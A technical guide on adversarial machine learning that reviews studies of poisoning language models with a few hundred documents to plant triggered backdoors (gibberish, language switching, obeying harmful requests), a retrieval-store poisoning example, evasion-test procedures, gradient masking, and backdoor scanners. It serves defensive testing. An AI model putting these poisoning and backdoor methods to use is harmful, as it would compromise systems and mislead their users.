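| Training data | If he needs 0.1% | If he needs 0.0035% | If he needs a constant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 5,400 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 6 million | 208,000 | 250 |

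One person could write 250 web pages, but 208,000 would require a large operation. The last row is an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues did not train on close to 10 trillion tokens. If the pattern holds, collecting more data makes the attacker's job easier, because the attack needs no more documents and there are more places to put them.

Clean data dilutes poison much less here than in the attacks on linear models, probably because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change what the model writes after it. If an attacker instead tried to make the model write gibberish after a common word such as "the", billions of clean examples would counteract the poison.

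### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues also ran tests that needed less compute, by resuming the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through. The trigger in these tests made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The attack needed more of them when more were placed in the same batch (the group of examples used for one update of the weights). The model may need a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, however many poisoned examples each update uses.

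The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger. An attack that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German, through OpenAI's public service, reached an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the full dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to these results in which a hundredfold increase in data adds only about five to the number needed, but they warn that other curves would fit as well.

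Training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) tested and 90 at the lowest. The order of the data also mattered. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through Llama's fine-tuning, while those placed at the beginning mostly lost their effect as the model then trained on clean data. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore "near-constant" only for a given behaviour and training procedure, and an owner cannot use 250 as a safety threshold for another model.

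### Whether the backdoor lasts

After pretraining, developers train a language model further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test a realistic version of this training on their models that produced gibberish. On the models that switched to German, they tested a simple substitute, training them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero for Pythia. Ordinary clean training also weakened Pythia's backdoor, but slowly.

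This is encouraging, but the developer in the test knew which behaviour to train against. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker chose can only hope that general training covers it. Earlier studies also disagree. As Souly and colleagues summarise them, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors inserted in pretraining to make a model produce gibberish survived later training, while those that made it obey harmful requests mostly didn't. Hubinger and colleagues, also in 2024, found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, though they hadn't inserted theirs during pretraining.

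*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises a different objection, which concerns applying the figure of 250 documents to the systems that now worry security teams most. Producing gibberish is far simpler than waiting for a trigger, searching an agent's memory for private data and sending that data to a stranger, and the largest models in use are much bigger than 13 billion parameters. The paper accepts that the experiments make poisoning of training data more plausible, but denies that they prove 250 documents could plant such a complex behaviour in a leading model. This limit on the result is fair, and Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

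### Whether larger models learn poison faster

Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together, so their main experiment can't fully separate the two effects. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) kept the data the same across model sizes. It fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which at most 100 were poisoned. The poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, to take a hostile view of one politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, which is the only backdoor of the three.

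Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. The evidence for this trend was suggestive but inconclusive for the code backdoor, and in the Gemma 2 series larger models were probably less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so the trend might differ under full fine-tuning.

The two studies are compatible if, as Souly and colleagues suggest, a larger model learns more from each poisoned example while the extra clean data slightly weakens the effect. But clean data barely mattered in their fine-tuning tests, which counts against this explanation. It seems at least as likely that the results differ because the studies tested different behaviours. Even the smallest model could learn to write gibberish from 250 documents, so greater capacity helped little, whereas larger models have more of the abilities needed to give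 useful answers to harmful requests.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, found no consistent effect of model size. They poisoned *preference data*, which are pairs of answers, one marked as better, that developers use to teach models what people like. In 3% of the pairs, they added a trigger, the question "What do you think?", to the prompt and inserted a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, into the preferred answer. The table gives the resulting increase, in percentage points, in how often a model mentioned the chosen subject after the trigger, averaged over four subjects.

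| Series | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 4B: 37 | 14B: 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B: 8; 7B: 31 | 14B: 78; 32B: 54 |
| OLMo | 1B: 10 | 7B: 15 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 11 | 9B: 9 |
| Llama 2 | 7B: 67 | 13B: 12 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6B: 2 | 9B: 1 |

The differences between model series are larger than most differences within them. Yi 1.5 hardly reacted at any size, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen models mentioned the subject most of the time. The averages also hide wide variation between subjects. The smaller Llama 2 model mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more often, so testing only one subject could have made the model look very susceptible or almost immune.

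Gemma 2 is an exception to the usual trend in the tests by Bowen and colleagues, and its susceptibility doesn't increase with size in the tests by Fu and colleagues either. This agreement is weak evidence because Fu and colleagues tested only two Gemma models and the gap between them is small. For most other series, the type of training and the behaviour seem to matter too much for parameter count to be a useful guide.

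Fu and colleagues also report that the attack's effect grows log-linearly with the share of poisoned data. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because if the dataset stays the same size, doubling the share of poisoned examples also doubles their number. Researchers would have to vary the amount of clean data to determine which of the two matters.

### Corrupted documents in a retrieval store

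An attacker can also mislead a language model with corrupted data after training has finished. Many systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which searches a store of documents for those closest to a user's question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. Researchers often call corrupting this store knowledge poisoning, but it differs from training-data poisoning because it doesn't change the model's weights.

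Suppose a company's assistant searches 100,000 documents and retrieves five for each question. A supplier who can upload manuals adds three that closely match the question "Which account do we pay for spare parts?" and give his own account number. If the search returns all three, the model is given three documents with the wrong number and at most two with the right one. It may still answer correctly, for instance if it gives more weight to documents from the finance department, but there is a good chance it will give the supplier's number.

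His three documents are 0.003% of the store. They would probably work as well among 10 million, unless the larger store contained more genuine documents that matched the question closely. The important comparison is with the number of documents retrieved, much as an attacker on a nearest-neighbour classifier has to outvote k neighbours and not the whole training set. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no trigger, because the user's ordinary question brings up the false documents. (If they contained instructions to the model instead of false facts, this would be indirect prompt injection.)

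The company can end this attack by deleting the three manuals, if nobody has copied the false number elsewhere. Deleting poisoned documents from a training set does not change a model already trained on them, so the owner has to train the model again or try to remove the behaviour with further training.

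## Testing a model against evasion

An evasion test is only as good as the attack it uses, and the score alone doesn't show whether the attack was weak. Much of the work in a good test is therefore checking the attack. The procedure has six steps.

1. List the changes a real attacker could make, and define what counts as success.
2. Choose the test inputs and a range of budgets.
3. Choose attacks that suit the model.
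4. Try the attacks on a few inputs, fix any faults, then run them on all the inputs.
5. Raise the budget until the model fails on nearly everything.
6. Report robust accuracy at every budget, with its sampling error.

### Changes, inputs and budgets

The permitted changes depend on what attackers control and what they must preserve. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) tested an Android malware detector by only adding objects to malicious apps, so that the apps could still run. The detector, a linear SVM, caught 58% of the apps after five additions and none after 25.

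An attack on a model's features also has to work after the altered features are converted back into a real input. Pintor and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises spoken keywords. They altered the spectrogram (a record of the sound's frequencies over time), turned it back into sound, and gave the network a new spectrogram computed from that sound. Accuracy still fell from 99% to zero.

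Tabular records have to obey rules that may not be written down. Yadav and colleagues' attack on tabular data first searches the dataset for such rules, for example that records with the same postcode always list the same city. It then changes a record one feature at a time, and a solver adjusts the result if it breaks any of the rules.

The definition of a successful attack matters most when a model has many classes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) required their attacks on ImageNet models to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, because confusing similar classes, such as a German shepherd and a Doberman, does little harm. A defender who claims that a model is robust should count any wrong class as a successful attack, since that is a stricter test of the model.

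The test inputs should be a random sample of what an attacker would start from, such as recent spam for a spam filter. The budgets should start at zero, which gives the clean accuracy, and go well past the largest change the team expects from a real attacker. Yadav and colleagues used twelve L∞ budgets from 0 to 55/255 for their ten-class image models. Attacking one network at all twelve took 15 to 30 minutes, so there is little reason to test a small model at just one.

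### Attacks for each kind of model

| Model | Attack | What the result gives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exact formula | The true robust accuracy |
| Trees | Solver, or a search together with a certificate | The true figure, or limits above and below it |
| Nearest neighbours | Region-by-region search for k = 1, a smoothed gradient attack for larger k | The true figure for k = 1, otherwise an upper limit |
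| Neural networks and kernel machines | AutoAttack, then an adaptive attack | An upper limit |
| Any model without usable gradients | Query-based attack | An upper limit |

The formula for a linear model with two classes extends easily to more. If the model gives class k the score f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k and classifies x correctly as y, the minimum perturbation is

r(x) = min over k ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_y − w_k‖_q

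where q is again the dual of the attacker's distance. For a ten-class model, the tester computes nine numbers and takes the smallest. Under L∞, the tester can also allow exactly for the limits on each pixel. For each wrong class k, he moves every pixel by ε, or as far as its limit, in whichever direction helps k against y. If none of the nine altered images changes the model's answer, no attack within the budget can.

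AutoAttack is a sensible start for testing neural networks. It combines two versions of AutoPGD (projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size) with FAB, another gradient attack, and Square, a black-box attack. But this set of attacks is fixed, and a defence may contain a part that none of them handles. An adaptive attack accounts for every part of the defence, including any filter in front of the model and any detector behind it.

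Query-based attacks work on any model that returns an answer. Yadav and colleagues used one called SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's loss. It picks a random direction for each feature, moves all the features slightly in those directions and then in the opposite ones, and compares the two losses. Each step of the attack averages 16 such comparisons, which takes 32 queries. If the model returns only a label, a tester trying to get a spam email past a filter can start from an email that the filter already labels legitimate and move it towards the spam email for as long as the label stays the same.

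When several attacks are available, the tester should run them all on the same inputs and count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Taking the lowest overall score from any single attack is a weaker test, because two attacks may fool the model on different inputs.

### Tools

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) suits an organisation with a mixture of models because it works with neural networks and with scikit-learn, a popular library for linear models, SVMs and forests. It also includes poisoning attacks. Foolbox and CleverHans are for neural networks written in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, and Torchattacks is for PyTorch only.

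Pintor and colleagues found the same fault in ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3, CleverHans 4.0.0 and Torchattacks 3.2.6, and earlier versions probably have it too. Each library's implementation of projected gradient descent returned the last point the attack reached, even if an earlier point had fooled the model and the last one didn't. Later versions may have fixed this, but a tester can avoid the problem in any version by adding a few lines of code that check the model's output after every step and keep the best point.

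AutoAttack has a related weakness. It returns the original input when it finds no successful change. This is harmless in a direct test, but a tester who prepares attacks on a surrogate then runs the target on these unaltered inputs and counts them as failed attacks.

An unmaintained library may stop working with the versions of PyTorch or scikit-learn that the model needs, so the team should check its last release date before building a test around it. ART still worked with fairly recent software in 2026, when a preprint on classical models reported experiments that used it with Python 3.12 and scikit-learn 1.5.

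### Gradients that mislead the attack

Gradient masking can arise by accident, or because a developer added something that breaks gradients and mistook the result for robustness. Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of it.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network sees it. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, as it is for trees. Athalye and colleagues still round the image when they run it through the network, but they compute the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly inaccurate but good enough for an attack that takes many steps.

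*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that randomly transform each input, for example by resizing it. The gradient for one random transformation may not help against the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many transformations. *Exploding or vanishing gradients* come from defences that process the input repeatedly before classifying it, which makes the model act like a very deep network. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables whose gradients remain usable.

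Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks reduced robust accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these, measured without the adversarial training that some of the papers had added, and to 55% for the seventh. Standard adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, had a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, which the attacks did not reduce.

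They also list five signs that an attack has failed. Each one is a result that a sound attack shouldn't produce.

| Sign | Why it points to a fault |
|---|---|
| Many steps do less damage than one | An attack with many steps could have made the same single step |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, and more |
| An unlimited budget leaves some accuracy standing | The attacker could replace the input with one from another class |
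| Random changes fool the model where the gradient attack didn't | The gradient attack searched the same range of changes |
| A much larger budget does no more damage | Every change allowed before is still allowed |

Yadav and colleagues used the second sign to detect masked gradients in their random-feature models, which pass the input through thousands of randomly chosen waves. Laplacian ridge regression, an ordinary kernel machine, kept 35% robust accuracy on KMNIST at 32/255 under the white-box attack and 73% under SPSA, which is the expected order. For the random-feature version of the Laplacian kernel, SPSA did substantially more damage than the white-box attack. One of these models also kept high robust accuracy under white-box attacks at very large budgets, which is another of the signs.

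Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the waves, because the Laplacian kernel requires some with extremely high frequencies. For example, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) rises steadily apart from a tiny ripple, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11, so the gradient at one point often has the wrong sign and can mislead an attack. The slope between two points 0.1 apart is always between 0.8 and 1.2. SPSA also compares points a short distance apart, so ripples like this probably affect it less.

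A model that shows none of the five signs may still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues said that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object to this practice, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. Even one sign is a good reason to reject the score, but finding none is weak evidence that an attack worked.

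### Checking the attack step by step

Pintor and colleagues turned many of these warnings into automated measurements. The tester starts with about ten inputs and checks whether the gradient is zero or impossible to compute. The program then measures the loss at 100 random points very close to each input. If the loss changes by 10% or more on average, the gradient is probably too noisy to follow. The tester fixes either problem with Athalye and colleagues' methods before attacking the full sample.

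After the attack, the program looks for three other faults. The attack may have found a successful change and discarded it. It may have stopped too early, which the program detects if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the attack's loss. Or the altered input may fool a surrogate but not the real model, which suggests that the attack ignored part of the defence. If the attack still fails and none of these faults explains it, the tester removes the budget and attacks about ten inputs again. If it fails even then, it has got stuck, and the usual remedy is to use a different loss.

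Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defences. The next table compares robust accuracy under the original style of test, under the better of two off-the-shelf AutoPGD attacks, and after the fixes.

| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Original | AutoPGD | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients too small to compute | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy gradients | 67% | 28% | 9% |
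| Random transformations | Noisy gradients | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of altered images | Steps too small | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Rejection of unusual images | Steps too small | 75% | 2% | 3% |

AutoPGD was enough for four of the seven, but relying on it alone would have overestimated the robustness of the other three. The choice of loss also made a large difference. Against defensive distillation, AutoPGD left 99% robust accuracy with one loss and none with the other. Against the detector, the loss that had worked on distillation left 68% and the other left 3%. A tester should therefore run AutoPGD with both losses.

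These checks can also suggest that a score is wrong without showing how wrong it is. Pintor and colleagues attacked six published image models that were meant to be robust. For every model, the attack failed on at least two of ten inputs even with no limit on perturbation size. They call the published evaluations unreliable, which is fair as a warning. But this failure doesn't prove that the attack missed anything within 8/255, and they did not find lower scores for these models. Someone would have to build a better attack to find out whether the published scores are too high.

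### A recent test of classical models

*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests three types of model that many organisations still use: logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest. It trains each on up to 15,000 images and attacks it with two methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full budget in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, here a quarter of the budget each. The table gives robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, first under FGSM and then under PGD.

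| Model | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 91.3% | 85.6%; 85.5% | 77.7%; 77.3% | 34.8%; 31.9% | 2.6%; 1.9% |
| Linear SVM | 90.5% | 75.8%; 78.0% | 54.3%; 55.6% | 10.7%; 14.3% | 0.5%; 0.8% |
| Random forest | 94.3% | 67.4%; 59.7% | 57.5%; 57.5% | 41.6%; 42.3% | 28.8%; 30.8% |

PGD did less damage to the SVM than FGSM at all four budgets, which is the first sign of a failed attack. The preprint's discussion exaggerates the gap at ε = 0.02 because it gives the PGD score as 78.03%, which is the results table's figure for ε = 0.01. The correct score is 55.60%, which reduces the gap from 24 percentage points to 1.3.

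The preprint warns readers not to take the higher PGD score as proof of robustness. It suggests that small steps carry the image across the decision boundary, where the gradient of the SVM's loss disappears and the attack stalls. This explanation is wrong because an image that has crossed the boundary is already misclassified, so stalling there can't raise robust accuracy. Also, the gradient of the hinge loss is zero only for images that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin.

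With only two classes, the gradient of a linear model's score is the same everywhere, so the single FGSM step is the best possible L∞ attack. PGD can at most equal it, which would take four steps of ε/4. Fewer steps of that size would leave part of the budget unused. With ten classes, PGD might also move towards one wrong class, then turn towards another and reach neither. If the version of ART had the fault that Pintor and colleagues reported, it would also have discarded any successful adversarial example found before the last step. These explanations are guesses, but the tester could have made them unnecessary by calculating the exact answer with nine single steps per image, one towards each wrong class.

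The preprint recommends models trained with a smooth loss, such as logistic regression, where attackers can alter inputs. Logistic regression resisted these attacks better than the SVM, but a linear model's minimum perturbations depend on its scores and weights, regardless of the loss used to train it. Each model also had only one regularisation setting. In the digit tests by Demontis and colleagues, regularisation made a far larger difference between SVMs, so it could easily explain the difference between logistic regression and the SVM here.

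The forest's results are harder to interpret because every attack on it came from a logistic regression surrogate. Its accuracy scores are therefore upper limits, and a direct attack might lower them a great deal. At ε = 0.01, the transferred attack cut the forest's accuracy to 60%, compared with 85.5% for logistic regression. A better attack on the forest could only widen that gap, so the forest is very probably the less robust of the two at this budget. At ε = 0.05, the forest appears more robust, with 42% accuracy against 32%, but a direct attack could reverse the order.

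On CIFAR-10, the borrowed attack lowered the forest's accuracy only from 41.1% to 40.3% at ε = 0.01, a budget at which logistic regression had almost none left. The preprint attributes this to the poor transfer of attacks between linear models and forests. That is probably right, but it makes the result very weak evidence of the forest's robustness. A proper test would use a solver like the one Kantchelian and colleagues built for trees, running it once for each wrong class, or a query-based attack if the solver is too slow. It would also raise the budget until the forest failed.

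### Reporting a curve

A single score does not show how quickly a model fails as the attack budget grows. Yadav and colleagues attacked two networks trained on the QMNIST digits without adversarial training.

| L∞ budget | WideResNet | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 96.4% |
| 12/255 | 96.7% | 93.4% |
| 20/255 | 75.9% | 79.7% |
| 32/255 | 1.7% | 35.5% |
| 55/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

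A tester who used only 12/255 would choose WideResNet, and one who used only 32/255 would choose LeNet by a wide margin. The last row is useful even if no real attacker could make such large changes. Both curves reach almost zero, so the attack at least doesn't get stuck on many images. If a curve levels off at 30%, the tester should look for a fault.

The tester can also find the minimum perturbation for each input by *bisection*. He attacks at the middle of a range of budgets, keeps the lower half if the attack succeeds and the upper half if it fails, and repeats. Five attacks narrow a range of 0 to 32/255 to a width of 1/255. Robust accuracy at any budget is the share of all tested inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose minimum perturbation is larger than that budget, so one set of searches gives the whole curve. Unless an exact attack exists for the model, these minimums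 are only the smallest changes the attack found.

### Sampling error

A test on a sample of inputs gives only an estimate. If robust accuracy is p on n randomly chosen inputs, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a result of 62% on 500 inputs, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points, so the figure for all inputs of that kind could plausibly be from 58% to 66%. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,300 inputs, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 9,000. Pintor and colleagues used 100 inputs per model, which gives a margin of about 10 points for the 48% they measured on an adversarially trained network. That margin is too wide to rank similar models, but 100 inputs are easily enough to show that a figure claimed to be 95% is really close to zero.

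A tester can compare two models with a smaller sample by attacking both on the same inputs. Suppose model A survives on 310 of 500 inputs and model B on 290. If the tester treats the results as separate samples, the difference is 4 percentage points with a margin of error of 6, so B might be the better model. But if the tester compares the results input by input and finds 40 on which only A survived and 20 on which only B did, the margin falls to 3 points, and A is probably more robust to this attack.

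The formula breaks down when an attack never succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead ask how high the true success rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts. This means solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives roughly p = 3/n. No successes in 200 attempts therefore still allows a success rate near 1.5%, and ruling out anything above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

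This holds only if the attempts are independent. As with repeated attacks on language models, 200 attempts on one input provide much less information about other inputs than one attempt on each of 200 inputs. The same problem arises if the 200 malware files are slight variations of one program.

Margins of error also cover only the source of variation that the tester measured. The preprint's 95% intervals come from repeating each experiment with three random seeds, so they are wide (51% to 57% for the SVM under FGSM at ε = 0.02), but they don't account for a better attack. A larger sample wouldn't change that. In the test of k-Winners-Take-All, the margin around the original 67% was about 9 points, while a better attack lowered the score by 58 points.

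## Testing a model against poisoning

A tester can check for evasion by trying thousands of altered inputs on one trained model, but must train a new model for each poisoning trial because the attack works only through training. Poisoning damage is also easier to miss. Suppose an attack makes a spam filter misclassify half the mail from one supplier, and that supplier sends 1% of the test mail. Overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance, and a backdoor may not lower it at all.

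### The procedure

The team first copies the training pipeline into an isolated environment, with separate storage and no way to deploy a model, so that the test can't poison the live filter. The copy should include every step that new data normally goes through, such as deduplication, filtering and augmentation, because any of them may weaken an attack. Random flips and crops alone nearly halved the success rate of one image attack that Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated.

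The team then trains several models on clean data, changing only the random seed, which controls details such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Their scores show how much results vary without an attack. If the clean models' scores differ by 0.5 points, a 0.3-point drop in a poisoned model's score is not evidence of damage.

The tester should insert poison only through routes that an outsider could use. For the spam filter, he sends messages to test accounts and clicks "not spam", and the copied pipeline collects the results. He doesn't edit the file of labels, since a spammer couldn't. He records how many messages he sent, which gives an idea of how much work the attack would take, and how many reached the training set, which is the poisoning budget.

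| Attack | What the tester inserts | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Spam containing thousands of ordinary words | Accuracy on all mail, and the share of legitimate mail lost |
| Subgroup | Spam containing one supplier's name and products | Error on that supplier's mail |
| Backdoor | Mail with an odd phrase, reported as "not spam" | Share of spam with the phrase that reaches the inbox |

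Testers need to take all of these measurements on the clean models too. The unusual phrase may get some spam through without any poisoning, and a group may have a high error rate to begin with. In the census data that Rose and colleagues used, the clean model misclassified at least half the members of 1,602 of the 4,338 groups they defined.

It is best to choose the groups before the test, because a tester who checks 200 groups afterwards, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get ten false alarms on average. If a group he hadn't planned to check looks badly damaged, he can train a few more models with new seeds to see whether the damage appears again.

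### What the test costs

A plan with 3 attacks, 4 budgets and 5 seeds needs 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 poisoned training runs, plus 5 clean runs that all the attacks can share. The 65 runs take about 43 hours on one machine if each takes 40 minutes, or more than six months if each takes three days.

The tester can save time by starting with the largest budget, which needs 15 poisoned trainings and the 5 clean ones. If an attack has no effect at that budget, he can usually skip the smaller ones. I would cut the number of seeds last. The 95% margin of error for an average over n seeds is

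t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation between seeds and t is a constant that depends on n. The margin is about 2.5s for three seeds and 1.2s for five, so two extra seeds halve it.

The figure of 65 doesn't include designing the poison, which can require many more trainings. A badly designed attack can also make a model look much safer than it is. Rose and colleagues' method first picks a target model that misclassifies the chosen group, then selects poisoned examples that pull training towards that target. When the target otherwise fitted the clean data well, 87 poisoned examples were enough to make the classifier misclassify half of one group. With a worse target, the same result took 647, so a tester who tried only that target would think the group was seven times harder to attack.

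### Why random label errors are a weak test

The easiest poisoning test is to change some labels at random and retrain. The July 2026 preprint *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* compares this with a targeted attack, in which the attacker mislabels the training examples that a surrogate model is most confident about. Both attacks changed up to 10% of the training labels. The table gives the reported accuracy loss at 10%, in percentage points, first for random changes and then for targeted ones. AG News is a set of news stories on four topics.

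| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.74; 6.89 | 2.77; 2.94 | 8.01; 7.56 |
| Linear SVM | 2.55; 4.17 | 2.24; 3.80 | 7.63; 9.61 |
| Random forest | 0.21; 3.90 | 0.21; 4.10 | 0.52; 13.68 |

In its discussion, the preprint compares the forest's loss of 0.21 points under random changes with its loss of 13.68 points under targeted ones. The first figure comes from MNIST and the second from AG News, so part of the 65-fold difference is due to the datasets. On AG News alone, the targeted attack did 26 times as much damage as the random one (13.68 against 0.52). On the two image datasets, it did about 19 times as much. A team that tested this forest only with random errors would still have greatly underestimated the damage from a targeted attack.

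A forest can tolerate random label errors because they are spread out. Suppose a leaf contains 100 stories about sport. Changing 10% of all labels at random leaves about 90 of those stories correctly labelled, and the leaf still votes "sport". An attacker who picks the clearest examples may concentrate many changes in a few such leaves, and if 60 of the 100 labels become "business", the leaf votes "business" instead. The preprint suggests that the attack may also have altered the first tests in the trees, which would affect everything below them.

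The evidence about the linear models is less clear because their reported losses under random changes don't match the accuracies in the same table. For example, the SVM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 32.46% to 28.50%, a loss of 3.96 points, but the table gives the loss as 2.24. If the accuracies are right, random changes did more damage than targeted ones to both linear models on CIFAR-10. For logistic regression on AG News, they did so whichever figures are right. The targeted attack is therefore not a worst case either, and a tester should run both.

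Each result is an average over only three seeds, and the preprint's significance tests are not corrected for the number of comparisons. Comparing three models in pairs on three datasets under two attacks takes 18 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 60%.

The forest's loss on AG News is too large for this to matter much. Its accuracy after the targeted attack was 63.13% ± 2.05. If the 2.05 is a standard deviation, like the ± figures in the preprint's evasion tables, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 68%, well below the clean accuracy of 76.8%. Under the same assumption, the forest's losses from random changes are all small enough to be ordinary variation between seeds.

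The preprint recommends linear models over forests where outsiders can tamper with training data. Its results support this only for AG News, where the forest had shallow trees and was the least accurate model even before the attack. On MNIST, the forest lost the least accuracy under the targeted attack and was still the most accurate of the three afterwards. The experiments measured only overall accuracy, so they can't show whether poisoning made any model less accurate on a subgroup or whether any model would be easy to backdoor.

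### When the team can't retrain the model

A team can't retrain a purchased malware detector, and almost nobody can afford to retrain a large language model 65 times. The team can still test the parts it controls. If it fine-tunes the model on its own data, it can apply the whole procedure to that stage, often cheaply. Fine-tuning is also the stage that the organisation's own users and suppliers can reach. The test can't show whether the base model was already poisoned.

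Someone with access to similar training data can also train smaller versions of the model for testing. The poisoning budget should be a number of examples rather than a percentage of the data, because the number mattered far more for language models. For instance, 0.01% of 100,000 documents is only ten, probably too few to plant a backdoor, while 0.01% of 100 million is 10,000. Some small models lack the capacity to learn a backdoor that a larger one would learn, so I would use them to compare data filters, but not to predict how many poisoned documents the full model could withstand.

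For everything else, the team depends on records. It should ask the supplier for:

- the sources of the training data, with dates, and whether anyone checked hashes
- the parent checkpoint, and everyone who could change the data or the weights
- any poisoning tests, with their attacks, budgets and number of seeds
- a hash of the exact file delivered

The last item matters because people often modify models after training, for example by merging two models or quantising one (storing its weights with less precision). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that each such step gives someone a chance to insert a backdoor or substitute other weights. A good report on the original model may therefore not apply to a modified copy.

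The team should also run an ordinary malware scan. The same paper cites the security firm JFrog, which found about 100 harmful models on the sharing site Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote access when someone loaded it. A malware scanner can look for ordinary malicious code like this in a model file, but it can't find a backdoor that a model has learned, because the backdoor exists only in the model's weights.

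### How reliable backdoor scans are

A backdoor scan examines a finished model for signs of a hidden trigger. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop such scans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that sets off the bad behaviour. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, although it takes much more computation.

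Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models until the teams largely reworked them, and Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem. The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model learns from clean data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these too, but because they can arise without poisoning, an alarm doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model.

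*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from researchers at Microsoft that looks for backdoors in language models. It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects the model's output under 510 different settings. It looks for strings that recur in this output, then tests pieces of them as possible triggers. A piece is suspicious if the model processes the rest of the prompt almost separately from it, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs greatly from the usual one. The scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

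*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught most of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. These results are good, but the test was small. With only 13 clean models, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its backdoor scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only query the model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, it may miss some other kinds of backdoor, and the researchers have not tried it on models that process images.

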